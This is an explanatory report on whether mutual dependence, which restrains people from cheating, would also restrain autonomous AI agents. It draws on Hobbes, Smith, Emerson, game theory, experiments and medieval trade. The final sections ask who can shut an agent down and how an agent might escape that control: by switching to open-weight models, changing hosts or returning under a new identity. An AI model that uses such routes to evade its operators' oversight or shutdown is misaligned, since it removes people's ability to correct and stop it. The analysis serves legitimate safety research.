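# Mutual dependence as a restraint on people, and whether it restrains AI agents

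## Why does needing other people restrain a person?

Mutual dependence means that people need things from one another that they cannot easily get elsewhere, such as food, paid work, credit, nursing, and company. Economists and sociologists have long seen it as one of the things that keep people from cheating each other. It also matters to a newer debate about which artificial intelligence (AI) systems society can safely let act on their own, because such systems may not need people the way people need each other.

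Suppose a roofer in a town of two thousand charges a customer for copper nails but uses cheap steel ones, which rust, and keeps the few hundred pounds he saves. Three winters later the slates begin to slide, a neighbour who knows about roofs finds the steel nails, and by spring people at the pub and the builders' merchant have heard about it. Even if nobody sues, customers call other roofers, the merchant wants cash in advance, and the man who used to lend him a van makes excuses. The roofer needed these people much more than he needed the money, and if he had thought it through, he would have bought the copper nails.

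What he did is called *defection*, which means taking a gain by breaking a rule, promise or expectation that others rely on. *Restraint by dependence* means that a person refrains from defecting because the people he needs would otherwise stop supplying what he needs.

The newer debate is about *AI agents*, systems that use tools, accounts and services to pursue a goal over many steps with little human direction.

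1. People need other people, for nearly everything they live on and for the whole of their lives.
2. Those others notice defection, or hear of it, and withdraw.
3. So defection usually costs a person more than it gains.
4. An AI agent may have no needs of this kind, or may be able to meet them without the goodwill of the people it deals with.
5. So the fact that society gets along with ordinary people may be poor evidence that it would get along with AI agents of ordinary ability.

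The conclusion leaves open whether AI agents would behave badly, since they might behave well for some other reason, such as their training. It also holds only if dependence is a good part of what keeps ordinary people tolerable, a claim the list does not include. If conscience and the police alone kept people tolerable, an agent without needs would not be missing any important restraint.

Even among people, others may fail to notice bad conduct or to withdraw because of it, and this is probably more likely among machines. A large retailer protects its reputation because customers consider it when choosing where to buy. According to *Agentifying Agentic AI* (2025), current systems of AI agents have no comparable way to track trust and reputation, which leaves them open to exploitation. Agents do have needs of a sort. An agent runs on computers that somebody owns, and it usually works for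 an *operator*, the person or firm that runs it and supplies its accounts, money and instructions. These needs may not restrain an agent the way a roofer's need for customers restrains the roofer, and each has to be considered separately.

### The precedent of ordinary people

The comparison with ordinary people comes from proposals to forbid or delay a particular kind of AI. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre urges governments to "close the gates" to systems that combine high levels of autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of scope and adaptability) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). He thinks people can still govern a system that has only one or two of these properties. He would let developers keep building powerful tools, but would cap the computation used to train and run AI and impose strict liability for harm on anyone who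 builds a system with all three. According to the campaign website, also called *Keep the Future Human*, nobody should build such systems until someone can guarantee that they are secure.

Aguirre observes in passing that the triple combination is "currently unique to humans". One could reply that ordinary adults act on their own initiative and can take on almost any task without needing a permit to go about their lives, though most are expert in very little. If society can live with billions of autonomous, general and moderately competent people, perhaps it could live with AI agents like that too, and the prohibition should begin only where expertise does.

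Aguirre's own scale of capability gives this reply some support. He distinguishes AI that performs a broad range of tasks at the level of an average person, AI that performs most tasks at the level of a human expert, and "full" artificial general intelligence, which would match or exceed the best human experts at essentially every cognitive task. He notes that no single human meets that last standard and that only a large group of top experts could. So his most serious warnings concern AI well above the level of an ordinary person. He also reports that by early 2025, AI of about average human competence had fitted into working life fairly smoothly, much like a bright temp with limitations. That experience doesn't settle the matter, because those systems mostly waited for instructions, and the reply concerns agents that act without waiting for them.

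A footnote in the same essay points to a more serious difficulty. Aguirre lists advantages that AI would have over human workers, including that it would not tire or have "other individual needs like humans"; its owners could also copy it along with everything it had learned, and run it faster by adding computing power. His point is about competition in the labour market, where a worker who needs nothing costs little to keep. But because such a worker needs nothing, nobody has much to take away from him either. Dan Hendrycks similarly argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that reciprocity makes sense only as long as humans can benefit AIs.

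The good record of ordinary people comes from people who need one another. Society has almost no experience of living beside general, autonomous beings who could leave everyone else and lose nothing. The human record is therefore not evidence of how such beings would behave, unless people's needs turn out to be irrelevant to their good behavior.

### Conscience, law and inability

People refrain from cheating for several reasons at once, which are easy to confuse because they so often lead to the same behavior. One way to distinguish them is to change a single circumstance and ask whether the behavior would change too.

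Suppose the roofer works on the house of a stranger who is about to emigrate and will sell to a developer who plans to demolish it. No customer will ever find out which nails he used. If he still uses copper nails, his conscience restrains him, or perhaps his pride in the trade. Dependence plays no part, because nobody he depends on will ever have a reason to stop dealing with him over this job.

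Now suppose the roofer has inherited a fortune and roofs houses for amusement. If the town stops hiring him, he will hardly notice, but a court can still fine him or send him to prison. Legal punishment is useful largely because it works on people who need nothing from their victims. However, it requires an authority with jurisdiction, proof to a legal standard, and a defendant with property to seize or a body to lock up, whereas customers can act on a rumour.

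Lastly, a person may be honest about some matter only because he doesn't know how to cheat. He may never have falsified an insurance claim, for example, because he can't work out the forms. Unlike the other cases, this inability has nothing to do with his motives, and it lasts only until he learns how. The distinction matters a good deal for AI agents, because an agent that has never defrauded anyone may only have lacked the skill, and that would not restrain a more capable successor.

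Adam Smith argued that merchants keep their word out of self-interest, which he thought was as deeply rooted in an Englishman as in a Dutchman. In a passage from his *Lectures on Jurisprudence*, reproduced in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2025), he observes that honesty and punctuality accompany commerce wherever it arrives. A dealer who makes perhaps twenty contracts in a day would lose more by merely appearing to cheat than he could gain by cheating his neighbours. This restraint works even if the dealer is not a good man, as long as he has many customers and they can talk to one another.

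### Rough equality and constant need

The view that ordinary people are safe to live among draws on two older ideas, that people are roughly equal in power and that they cannot do without each other. These ideas are easily confused, but they support the view in different ways.

Thomas Hobbes gives the classic statement of human equality in *Leviathan* (1651). He argues that nature has made people so nearly equal that no one can claim a benefit that another could not also claim. Even the weakest can kill the strongest, either by a secret plot or by joining with others who are in the same danger. Hobbes thinks people are even more equal in their mental faculties, apart from science, which very few people have and only in a few things. Like the modern reply to Aguirre, he describes a general, self-directing, inexpert human being.

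Hobbes thought the equality of such people led to conflict. People of equal ability have equal hope of getting what they want. Two people who want the same thing become enemies, and each, distrusting the other, does best to strike first. Without a common power to keep them in awe, people live in a condition of war. His argument therefore gives limited support to anyone who rests the precedent on equality alone. Rough equality explains why no one person can master all the rest for long, but not why the rest would feel safe.

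Hobbes comes closer to the idea of dependence when he explains how people escape from war. He names the fear of death among the passions that incline people to peace, but also the desire for the things that make life comfortable and the hope of getting them by industry. War destroys industry, because nobody plants or builds when they may not keep what they produce. Peace therefore offers each party more than safety. Yet Hobbes does not trust this motive to keep the peace by itself. He writes that promises get their strength from "fear of some evil consequence upon the rupture", and he wants a sovereign to enforce them. The phrase would cover a customer's refusal to come back as well as a magistrate's sentence, and much of this report concerns the difference between the two.

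Hobbes also describes a case in which the restraint is missing. Kings, "because of their independency", stand towards one another like gladiators, with weapons pointed and spies on each other's territory. By independency he means that kings answer to no common power. They may still need one another, since two hostile kingdoms can trade a great deal. Still, the example shows that agents of similar intelligence do not automatically share the peaceable habits of private people, since a king has no better a mind than his subjects but is in a different situation.

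The standard source for the other idea, need, is again Smith, in the chapter of *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) titled *Of the Principle which gives Occasion to the Division of Labour*. He writes that in almost every other species the grown animal is entirely independent. A human being in civilised society constantly needs the cooperation of great multitudes, but a whole life is barely long enough to win the friendship of a few. Friendship and charity cannot supply what he needs, so he has to show the butcher, the brewer and the baker that serving him is to their own advantage. Smith allows only one apparent exception, the beggar, and then mostly withdraws it, because the beggar buys his dinner with the coins people give him.

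Smith wrote the passage to explain how people obtain help and does not present it as a theory of good behaviour, but it implies a restraint. If the baker serves me because it pays him, he will stop once it no longer pays, as when a customer passes bad coins. A person who relies on multitudes also has to stay on decent terms with people he will never know well, whereas he might cheat them and keep his living if he relied only on three close friends.

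Smith argues in the same chapter that people differ much less in natural talent than is commonly supposed, and that the difference between a philosopher and a street porter is more an effect of the division of labour than its cause. If so, human experts depend on other people as much as anyone does. A surgeon could train only because others grew her food, and she can keep practising only while they continue to do so. An AI system starts out with its skills and does not have to specialise to have them, so the familiar observation that the ablest people are often the most dependent gives little reason to expect the same of able machines.

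### Emerson on power and dependence

The claim that people need each other is still vague, since needs vary in strength and a person who needs bread does not need any particular baker. The sociologist Richard Emerson made the idea more exact in *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962). He argued that power belongs to a relation, so saying that X has power is empty unless we add over whom. He complained that researchers instead treated power as a personal trait, like height, and looked for the powerful people in a town.

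Emerson defines A's dependence on B as rising with A's "motivational investment" in goals that B controls or helps to bring about, and falling as A can reach those goals outside the relation. He compares these two factors to demand and supply. He leaves how they combine as an empirical question, but insists on counting the difficulty of going elsewhere. An employee with other job offers depends less on his present employer, unless taking one would mean moving house or commuting two hours.

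Power he defines as the amount of resistance on B's part that A can potentially overcome. The theory then comes down to a pair of equations, in which P stands for power and D for dependence:

P(A over B) = D(B on A)

P(B over A) = D(A on B)

Each party has power over the other to the extent that the other depends on it. Their power may be unequal, and when it is equal it does not cancel out. Two people who depend heavily on each other each have a lot of power over the other, while two casual acquaintances have hardly any, though both relations are balanced. Emerson calls the average of the two dependences the cohesion of the relation. *Mutual* dependence here means high cohesion in which both parties strongly need each other.

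For Emerson, an actor can be a group as well as a person, which helps explain the roofer's position. Suppose he does sixty jobs a year. He depends only slightly on any one household, since losing it leaves him fifty-nine others, while a household with water coming through the ceiling may depend on him heavily. The roofer therefore has the advantage over each household, but the town as a whole has the advantage over him because its households talk to one another.

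Emerson would class this as one of four ways an unbalanced relation can move towards balance. The weaker party can care less about what the stronger party provides, or find it elsewhere. The stronger party can come to want more from the weaker, as when people give him status that he would be sorry to lose, or the weaker parties can band together and so deny him alternatives. Only the last two moves give anyone a new hold on the stronger party, because they make him more dependent on the weaker side rather than making the weaker side less dependent on him.

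Emerson also notes that a person who depends on another for love and respect may let himself be drawn into crime that he would normally resist. Dependence makes a person responsive to the wishes of the people he depends on, whatever those wishes are. It restrains the roofer because his customers happen to want sound roofs, but it can lead a getaway driver to help his friends commit a crime.

He also describes what he calls cost reduction, in which a party who must keep meeting another's demands changes his own values until doing so no longer hurts, and he suggests that children may adopt their parents' rules this way. If that is right, some of what passes for conscience in adults began as dependence in childhood. The roofer who uses copper nails on the doomed house might be acting on values he learned as a dependent child. Counting the occasions on which somebody fears losing a customer would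 therefore understate how much dependence matters in human life. An agent that never went through a helpless childhood might not pick up the same values later from a few commercial contracts.

### Four conditions

Emerson's two variables tell us how much hold one party has over another. They do not settle whether the hold restrains defection. A supplier may have enormous power over someone who cheats and never use it, because the supplier never learns of the cheating. Noticing is not among Emerson's variables, and he takes it largely for granted that each party is able to "grant or deny" what the other wants. Adding these two matters to his gives a working test. A dependence restrains an agent, human or artificial, when

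1. the agent needs the thing;
2. the supplier notices defection;
3. the supplier can and will withhold the thing;
4. the agent has no easy substitute for it.

The test is a tool for sorting cases, not an established theory. All four conditions have to hold, and a person may escape restraint if any one fails. A roofer with an inheritance no longer needs the work. Another needs it, but his nails stay hidden under the slates for thirty years, so nobody notices them. A third is the only roofer within fifty miles, so everyone who knows about his nails hires him anyway, because a bad roof is better than none. A fourth has a van and a new trade name, and can look for work in the next valley, where nobody has heard of him.

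These failures need different remedies. Inspection would catch the hidden nails but would not restrain the local monopolist, whose customers are already well informed. That would take a competitor, which in turn would not prevent concealment. The same will be true of AI agents. An agent's need for electricity, for instance, will do little to restrain it unless its supplier would know what it had done with the electricity and be willing to cut off the supply.

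The condition about withholding requires both the ability and the will to withhold, and people lack the will more often than one might think. A customer who drops a cheating supplier has to find a new one and perhaps endure a scene, while most of the benefit goes to future customers he has never met. If the cheat is useful enough, the people around him may prefer to put up with the cheating.

### The repeated game

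The *prisoner's dilemma*, a standard game in game theory, shows which quantities determine whether a person loses more than they gain by defecting. Two players each choose whether to cooperate or cheat, without knowing the other's choice. If both cooperate, each gets a reward R. If only one cheats, the cheater gets a larger payoff T, for temptation, and the cooperator gets the lowest payoff. If both cheat, each gets something between the lowest payoff and R. In the usual numbers, T is 5, R is 3, mutual cheating yields 1 and the victim gets 0. If the game is played only once, each player does better by cheating, whatever the other does (5 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0). Two sensible players therefore both cheat and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

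Repetition changes this, because a player who cheats today may lose his partner for later rounds. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a player gives to the next round compared with the present one. It reflects both his impatience and the chance that there will be no next round. Let d be the chance that others notice an act of cheating, and assume for now that whoever notices drops the cheat for good. Let V be the cheat's *outside option*, which is what he can still get per round once his present partners have dropped him.

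A player who always cooperates receives R now, δR next time, δ²R after that, and so on, which adds up to

R + δR/(1 − δ).

A player who cheats once and then behaves receives T now. With probability d his partners find out and he gets V in every later round; with probability 1 − d they do not, and he carries on at R. His total is

T + d · δV/(1 − δ) + (1 − d) · δR/(1 − δ).

Cooperation pays if the first total is at least as large as the second. Subtract what the two have in common and the condition is

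**T − R ≤ d · δ/(1 − δ) · (R − V).**

The left side is the one-off gain from cheating. The right side contains the chance of being noticed, the combined weight of all future rounds, and the loss in each of those rounds from falling back on the outside option. A player who plans to cheat every time until he is caught faces the same condition, because each new round presents the same choice.

With T = 5, R = 3 and δ = 0.9, the gain from cheating is 2 and the future rounds have a combined weight of 9. Cooperation is then worthwhile only if 2 ≤ 9d(3 − V), so the required chance of being noticed, d, depends only on V.

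| Outside option V | Loss per round, R − V | Least chance of notice at which cooperation pays |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.22 |
| 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.44 |
| 2.75 | 0.25 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 0 | none suffices |

The first row shows a roofer who has nowhere else to go. His neighbours need to catch only about one fraud in nine to deter him, which a small town can do easily. As his outside option, V, improves, they have to catch a larger share of frauds, and that share rises slowly at first and then steeply. Once V passes about 2.78, even certain detection fails to deter him. At V = 3, he loses nothing when people stop dealing with him.

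Most discussion of how to keep AI agents honest concerns d, which covers logs, audits and monitoring. The table suggests that V deserves at least as much attention. For a person, V is usually well below R, because moving to a new town means finding new lodgings and spending years rebuilding trust. For an agent, V might be close to R, particularly if the agent can return under a new identity. It may not even be clear who has lost the customers, since people can copy, branch and fine-tune agents, as *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026) points out.

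The restraint also weakens when δ falls, as it does if the roofer plans to retire soon. At δ = 0.5 and V = 1, the future weighs no more than the present, so only certain detection will keep him honest. If δ is any lower, even certain detection won't. Smith's dealer makes twenty contracts a day, so his next round is always about to begin. If his δ is 0.99, a one-in-a-hundred chance of being noticed is enough to keep him honest.

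The assumption that customers who notice a fraud always leave for good makes the restraint look stronger than it is. If customers act on only half of the frauds they notice, the chance of notice required to deter cheating doubles, from 0.11 to 0.22 in the first row. Forgiveness weakens the restraint further. If customers stay away for two rounds and then return, the required chance rises to about 0.58. If they stay away for only one round, cheating is profitable even when they notice every time.

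T may also be very large. With V = 1, δ = 0.9 and certain detection, a cheat can lose at most 18, so on these figures any single fraud that brings in more than 21 is worth committing. A clerk who handles small sums honestly for twenty years and then steals the pension fund need not have changed character.

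## How strong is this restraint among people, and where does it fail?

The inequality for repeated games gives only the conditions under which cheating would be a mistake, and people seldom work out what they would lose by cheating. To learn whether dependence changes what people do, researchers have to compare situations where others can find out about a cheat and stop dealing with him to situations where they cannot.

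### Gossip and exclusion in the laboratory

Feinberg, Willer and Schultz (2014), in *Gossip and Ostracism Promote Cooperation in Groups*, had 216 people, about 20 years old on average, play a *public-goods game*, in which the group does best if everyone gives but each member does best by giving nothing. Four players each received ten points, worth 2.5 cents apiece, and chose how many to put into a common fund, which the experimenters doubled and divided equally. A player therefore got back half a point for each point he gave. If all four gave everything, each finished the round with 20 points, but a player who kept all ten while the other three gave everything finished with 25.

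Everyone played three versions of the game, for six rounds each, and no two players met more than once in any version. In the basic version, players saw what the others in their group had given and then moved on to a new group that knew nothing about them. In the second version, each player could also send a note about one member of the old group to that person's next partners. In the third, the people who received these notes could vote anonymously to exclude someone from the coming round. Two votes excluded a player, who then earned nothing that round.

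These versions match two of the four conditions fairly closely. The notes let a player's future partners notice what he has done, and the vote lets them withhold what he wants.

| Version | Average given over six rounds, out of 60 | Average given in the first round, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 17.5 | 4.9 |
| Notes | 29.8 | 6.0 |
| Notes and exclusion | 42.9 | 6.8 |

The last total is lower than it might be because the researchers counted excluded players as giving nothing, and players were excluded in 15% of cases. Those who played gave about 8.4 points out of ten. Giving fell from round to round in the first two versions but rose in the third.

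The payoffs help explain why exclusion worked so well. In a group where everyone else gives everything, a free rider gains five points, but he forfeits 20 if an equally generous group excludes him from the next round. A one-in-four chance of exclusion therefore cancels the gain. Players sent notes more than four-fifths of the times they could, mostly about people who had given little, so a free rider could expect the next group to hear about him.

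Not all of the increase shows restraint, however. Some players may have wanted to give all along and felt safe doing so once they could keep free riders out. The first round provides better evidence, because people gave more if they knew that notes and votes would follow, even though nobody had yet received a note in that version. Players who were excluded also gave 2.86 points more afterward than before, whereas other players gave only 0.26 more over the same rounds. Part of that difference probably arose because people who have just given unusually little tend to give more next time anyway.

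In the basic version, players gave away almost half their points in the first round, to strangers who would never meet them again and could tell nobody about them. They may have been generous, confused, or used to behaving decently, but they were not afraid of losing partners. However, a whole round was worth only 25 cents before the doubling, and people may be more willing to behave decently when so little money is at stake.

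### Food for the sick

The Ache of Paraguay lived entirely by hunting and gathering until the 1970s, and now live in permanent settlements where they also farm. In *It's a Wonderful Life*, Gurven, Allen-Arave and colleagues (2000) asked whether Ache who share generously get more help when they cannot feed themselves. They recorded 380 food distributions over about four months in a settlement of 117 people. They also asked 50 adults about the last time they had been too ill or hurt to leave their beds, and who had brought them food. The 39 who reported a recent episode had typically spent three or four days in bed and had received, on average, about three items of food from 2.4 people, most of them from other households.

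People who gave away a larger share of what they produced received more food from more people. The share seems to have mattered more than the amount. Three adults who produced a lot but were relatively stingy gave other people an average of 42.8 kilograms each during the periods of observation. Twelve who produced little but shared nearly all of it gave an average of only 10.1 kilograms, yet they received more help when they were laid up. Neighbours may have taken the share as a sign of how someone would treat them in future, although three stingy providers are a very small sample.

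The sample is small, and two generous people strongly affect the result. One was ill for two months and the other for four years, and each named nine helpers. The difference shrinks without them but does not disappear. Gurven and colleagues also note that causation might run the other way, since many of the illnesses came before the sharing they observed, and someone who expects to be ill may take care to share.

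People also share food for reasons other than reciprocity. *Food Sharing*, a survey of the explanations, describes *tolerated scrounging*, in which the owner gives food away, with nothing in return, because hoarding it would lead to a fight or damage his reputation. A hunter may also give meat away to show how much he can catch. Tolerated scrounging explains the help for the sick less well than reciprocity does, because a person too sick to get out of bed cannot threaten anyone.

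Every patient received food from at least one person, so a stingy Ache lost only some of his help, and his own household might still feed him. This is a milder loss than the laboratory groups could impose, and probably closer to what happens in most of life.

### Merchants and their agents

The most disputed evidence comes from trade. In the eleventh century, Jewish traders known as the Maghribis, from the Muslim lands west of Egypt, did business around the Mediterranean. A merchant in Old Cairo would ship goods to an agent in Palermo, who sold them and sent back the money. The agent could easily report a lower price than he had received and keep the difference.

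The economic historian Avner Greif argues that the agents stayed honest because a man who cheated one merchant stood to lose the business of the others. In *The Maghribi traders* (2012), he also explains why merchants who had lost nothing would take part in the punishment. If every merchant expects the rest to shun known cheats, a known cheat has little future business to lose and is more likely to cheat again. Each merchant therefore does better to hire someone else, even if he doesn't care about the victim and thinks the cheat is no worse by nature than other men. If this is right, self-interest made the merchants willing to withhold their business, which customers are often unwilling to do.

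Greif's evidence is mostly letters from a synagogue storeroom in Old Cairo. One concerns Abūn ben Sadaqa, a trader accused of embezzling a Maghribi elder's money. Abūn complained that a former associate was ashamed to receive his letters, and wrote elsewhere that nobody in those lands would go into partnership with him. The historian Jessica Goldberg, whom Greif quotes, concluded that Abūn cleared his name but had little success in rebuilding his network.

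Edwards and Ogilvie (2008), in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions and Social Capital*, object that the Maghribis could turn to the law through Jewish courts, Muslim judges and the sultan's officials, and that informal cooperation usually went together with formal partnerships. In the journal version, *Contract enforcement, institutions, and social capital* (2011), Edwards and Ogilvie claim that none of Greif's examples shows that a coalition of traders existed. They accept that some traders formed a web of trusted associates, which helped to enforce agreements, but say that it had no clear membership and did not exclude outsiders. They also say that the Maghribis combined reputation with law much as European merchants did.

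Greif replies partly by disputing translations. Edwards and Ogilvie took one of Abūn's letters to mean that his accusers spoke in a court of law, but the original word, *majlis*, can mean any hall where people gather. Greif also counts cases, and finds at most six court papers from trade disputes in one collection of 745 documents. Across the records, he counts six lawsuits about agents' conduct and thirteen about the estates of agents who died abroad. Because a merchant could deal through agents hundreds of times, such dealings must have far outnumbered deaths abroad, so merchants apparently took very few of their quarrels with agents to court.

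The count is weaker evidence than it seems, as Greif recognises, because a court that deters cheating will also hear few cases. His comparison with Genoa is more persuasive. About 15% of the Maghribi letters' content concerns the conduct of other traders, whereas a historian who read thousands of letters in a sixteenth-century Genoese archive found none that shared the details of a deal with outsiders. Merchants have little reason to write so much about one another's agents unless they intend to act on what they learn.

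Greif and his critics are now closer than their tone suggests. In *Debate Regarding the Magrhibi Traders*, Greif says his critics first called the courts the main means of enforcement and later concluded that the evidence is too thin to say how much the courts mattered. Both sides accept that traders cared about their reputation with people they might need, but they disagree about how much that concern restrained the traders.

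### Jobs and reoffending

A person with a job has an employer to lose, which might keep him out of trouble. The sociologist Christopher Uggen tested this in *Work as a Turning Point in the Life Course of Criminals* (2000), using data from an American experiment that offered low-paid jobs at random to people with criminal records. The random offers matter because people who find and keep jobs differ from those who don't, and those differences could themselves explain a difference in crime. Among people aged 27 or older, those offered a job reported less crime and fewer arrests than those who weren't. The jobs made little difference among people in their teens and early twenties.

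Later work was less encouraging. In 2005, Visher, Winterfield and Coggeshall pooled eight randomised trials of job programmes for former offenders and found no significant effect on rearrest overall. This finding may not apply to people with good jobs, because a programme job usually pays little and ends after some months whatever the worker does, so he has little to lose by offending. Even where jobs did reduce crime, we cannot tell from the trials whether workers feared dismissal or simply had some money and less free time.

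### Law and conscience at the same time

Of these studies, the experiment best isolates the effect of dependence, because nobody in the laboratory could sue a free rider and the basic version shows roughly how much people gave without any fear of losing partners. But the notes may have worked partly through shame, since a player may hate the thought of strangers reading that he is selfish, whether or not he loses points.

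Outside the laboratory, the motives are harder to separate. Around 1040, a merchant in Old Cairo accused a Tunisian agent, Yaḥyā ben Mūsā, of failing to send him the proceeds of a sale. Yaḥyā wrote that after a power of attorney arrived in Tunisia, people turned against him and his debtors kept what they owed. Edwards and Ogilvie treat the power of attorney as a separate matter, while Greif connects it with the same dispute. On Greif's reading, the document harmed Yaḥyā by making the dispute known to his neighbours. His accuser, who had already gone to court several times without success, threatened to publicise Yaḥyā's conduct to Jewish communities "in east and west" if the judges failed to settle the case. The legal pressure on Yaḥyā cannot be measured separately from the threat to his reputation.

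Conscience raises a deeper difficulty, because dependence may have produced it in the species as well as in the child, as Emerson's account has it. *Two Key Steps in the Evolution of Human Cooperation* (Tomasello, Melis and colleagues, 2012) proposes the interdependence hypothesis, in which early humans came to rely on foraging together, so that each had a stake in the others, and people who cheated were passed over as partners. Later, the paper suggests, when groups competed with one another, people extended the same skills and motives to the whole group and created norms and institutions. If this is right, someone who now keeps a promise to a stranger is acting on a motive that evolved among people who needed each other.

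The hypothesis concerns a past that no one can observe, and it has a rival. Tomasello and Gonzalez-Cabrera (2017), in *The Role of Ontogeny in the Evolution of Human Cooperation*, discuss an account by the anthropologist Kristen Hawkes that begins with infants, who had to win care from adults other than their mothers. Both accounts start from need but differ over whose need mattered. If either is correct, the points that players gave away in the basic version show only that decency can persist when the need that prompted it is absent, not that people would have become decent without dependence.

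### When one of the four conditions fails

**Mutual dependence restrains people less when they can easily find other partners.** The Maghribi records describe traders who, like the roofer, started again elsewhere. Around 1075 Abraham ben Faraj formed a partnership with Yahūda ben Mūsā, and ten years later Yahūda was still trying to get an account or any money from him. Abraham had meanwhile made a large profit by trading with Byzantine merchants, outside the circle where Yahūda's complaints would have hurt him most. Greif knows of seven cases in which people, both Jews and Muslims, escaped their obligations by going abroad. The laboratory players could not escape this way, because an excluded player had to wait until the next round to join another group, and that group received the notes about him.

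**Nobody notices.** Low contributions were also unrealistically easy to notice in the laboratory, because the computer showed what everyone contributed. A merchant in Old Cairo could not see the market in Palermo. Khallūf ben Mūsā sold a partner's pepper there early, at a low price, because he was afraid of suspicion. When he later got more for his own pepper, he shared the gain, though the law did not require him to. This shows that he valued his good name, but also that an honest sale at a bad moment could look much like fraud. A dishonest agent could exploit the resemblance by blaming the market.

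The four disputes between Maghribi merchants and agents that reached a court were all about money that had failed to arrive, which a merchant is bound to notice. Greif infers that traders dealt with subtler offences, such as neglect, through reputation. They may have, but many of those offences may have gone unnoticed, and merchants could not write letters about frauds they had not detected. This kind of historical evidence therefore tends to make the restraint look more reliable than it was.

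The restraint can fail when a person no longer needs the people he deals with. A merchant called Abraham ben Saadya sent his brother to Old Cairo with a large quantity of goods. The brother became the pupil of an alchemist, who ran off leaving heavy debts, and the authorities seized the goods because they suspected the brother of helping him escape. The brother got the goods back by bribery, but Abraham then had to ask the Jewish court to help him recover them from his brother. Greif observes that the brother saw his future in alchemy, so he had little reason to worry about his reputation among traders.

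A more frightening case is the lone attacker who plans to kill strangers and then die or spend his life in prison. He no longer wants anything that his neighbours could refuse him. He may have behaved well for the 40 years he needed them, but that record is weak evidence about the danger he poses now, because he still had something to lose then. Few people reach this state, which is one reason society can tolerate the weakness, but a single attacker can do enormous harm.

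**Restraint can fail when the people who notice misconduct depend too much on the wrongdoer to stop cooperating.** A quarry owner who employs half the people in a valley might cheat his workers of overtime pay. They all know, but any one of them who quits loses his wages, while the owner loses only one worker. The local shopkeeper disapproves, but his income depends on what the quarrymen spend. The quarrymen could hurt the owner by stopping work together, as Emerson's weaker parties do when they form a coalition, but each would have to trust the others to join and might go hungry first. Players in the exclusion game didn't have this problem because they voted in secret, all needed the group equally, and faced no retaliation for voting against a free rider.

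### Bad norms and silent victims

The groups in the laboratory happened to want contributions, and Feinberg and colleagues report that players never excluded the person who had given most. They contrast this with other experiments in which people punished generous members or wanted to expel them, perhaps because generosity makes everyone else look stingy. A player who depended on a group that punished generosity would learn to give less.

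Maghribi traders relied on a Jewish community whose leaders opposed the use of Muslim courts. In one case, a Jewish court forbade the use of a deed that a Muslim court had issued. A trader with a good case might therefore hesitate to go to the outside judge who could help him. People hesitate in the same way in families and firms that expect their members to settle matters privately, and this helps whoever has the most influence inside. Among the Ache, help did not depend on generosity alone. When ill, young men received the most food and older women the least, a difference that Gurven and colleagues connect with standing in the settlement.

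Victims sometimes keep quiet out of self-interest. Greif points out that where a court might award compensation, a cheated merchant may do better not to tell other merchants, because an agent who keeps his other clients can afford to pay. Other people may also want the dispute dropped. When a merchant quarrelled with an agent in Palermo, a fellow trader wrote that the agent was not at fault and that the dispute worried everyone. Greif attributes this worry to the risk that the agent, if he lost his good name, would have less reason to be honest with his other clients. An agent's associates therefore have a motive to defend him whether or not he is innocent.

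The opposite error is just as possible, because people can act on a false rumour. The leader of the North African Jews assured Yaḥyā ben Mūsā that his accuser was known for making false claims. But Yaḥyā's debtors had stopped paying him, and his name later appears on a list of people who received charity from the community.

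## Who can cut off an AI agent's computing power and model access?

Suppose a furniture shop uses an AI agent to arrange its deliveries. A program on a rented server sends a record of the work so far to a *model*, the trained system that selects the next step, and the model returns one, such as asking a courier for a price. The program takes that step over the network, using a password the shop gave it, and adds the courier's answer to the record. It then sends the record back to the model for another step. One delivery may take dozens of these rounds. Every round uses the model and the server, and most also use storage, a network connection and credentials (the passwords and keys that open accounts). If somebody withdraws any of these, the agent stops at the next step that requires it.

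Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) observe in *Self-Sovereign Agent* that today's agents usually run on computing power and tools that a human operator provides, and that the operator can easily end them by shutting down the program or revoking its credentials. Few people need an employer as badly as these agents need their operators. A roofer who loses his best customer still has food in the house and time to think about what to do, but an agent without a model cannot even work out where to find another one. The loss is milder for an agent in one respect, because an agent whose records are in storage can resume months later where it left off, while the roofer gets hungry as he looks for work.

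An agent also depends on the people who replace failed disks and keep the cooling running. They rarely know what a particular machine is computing, so they could hardly withhold their work from one dishonest agent.

### Closed models and open weights

A model consists mostly of its *weights*, the numbers that are set during training and determine its replies. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private and runs the model on customers' requests, so it can stop an agent by closing the account the agent uses. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights and cannot take them back. An agent that uses an open-weight model still needs a host, but anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy.

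*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 agents and found that almost all relied on closed models, namely OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini. These three companies could therefore stop most of the agents in the index. However, the index covers popular products and prominent developers, so it may understate how many agents run on open-weight models.

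If one developer cuts off an operator, the operator may be able to switch to another. Nine of the 30 agents let customers choose among models from different companies. Such an agent can keep its instructions, records and accounts when its model changes, although it is debatable whether it is still the same agent.

In the repeated game, the outside option V of an agent on a closed model includes whatever it could still do on an open one. Developers of closed models therefore get part of their power over agents from their models' lead over open ones, and that lead may be short. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, August 2026) predicts, without giving a date, that many outside models, including open ones, will soon be about as good as OpenAI's at finding and exploiting security weaknesses. If the same happens with other skills, developers will lose much of their power over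 agents, and the companies that own the computers will matter more.

### Hosts, identity checks and wallets

Three companies also supply most of the world's cloud computing, in which customers rent computers over the internet. TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026) reports estimates by the analysts Synergy Research Group that Amazon had 26% of the market, Microsoft 19% and Google 16% in the third quarter of 2026. Together they had 61%, slightly less than in the first quarter, for which Computer Weekly's *Cloud revenues up 35% YoY in a hot market that’s accelerating* (2026) reports 63%. Newer companies that specialise in computing for AI, such as CoreWeave and Nebius, are growing quickly. They had 5% of the whole market in the first quarter but a much larger share of the AI business.

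In a market like this, each host has less power than its size suggests. Even a customer dropped by Amazon can still turn to hosts that hold nearly three-quarters of the market. To restrain customers the way a small town restrains its residents, hosts would have to tell each other whom they had dropped and why, and recognise a dropped customer who applied under another name.

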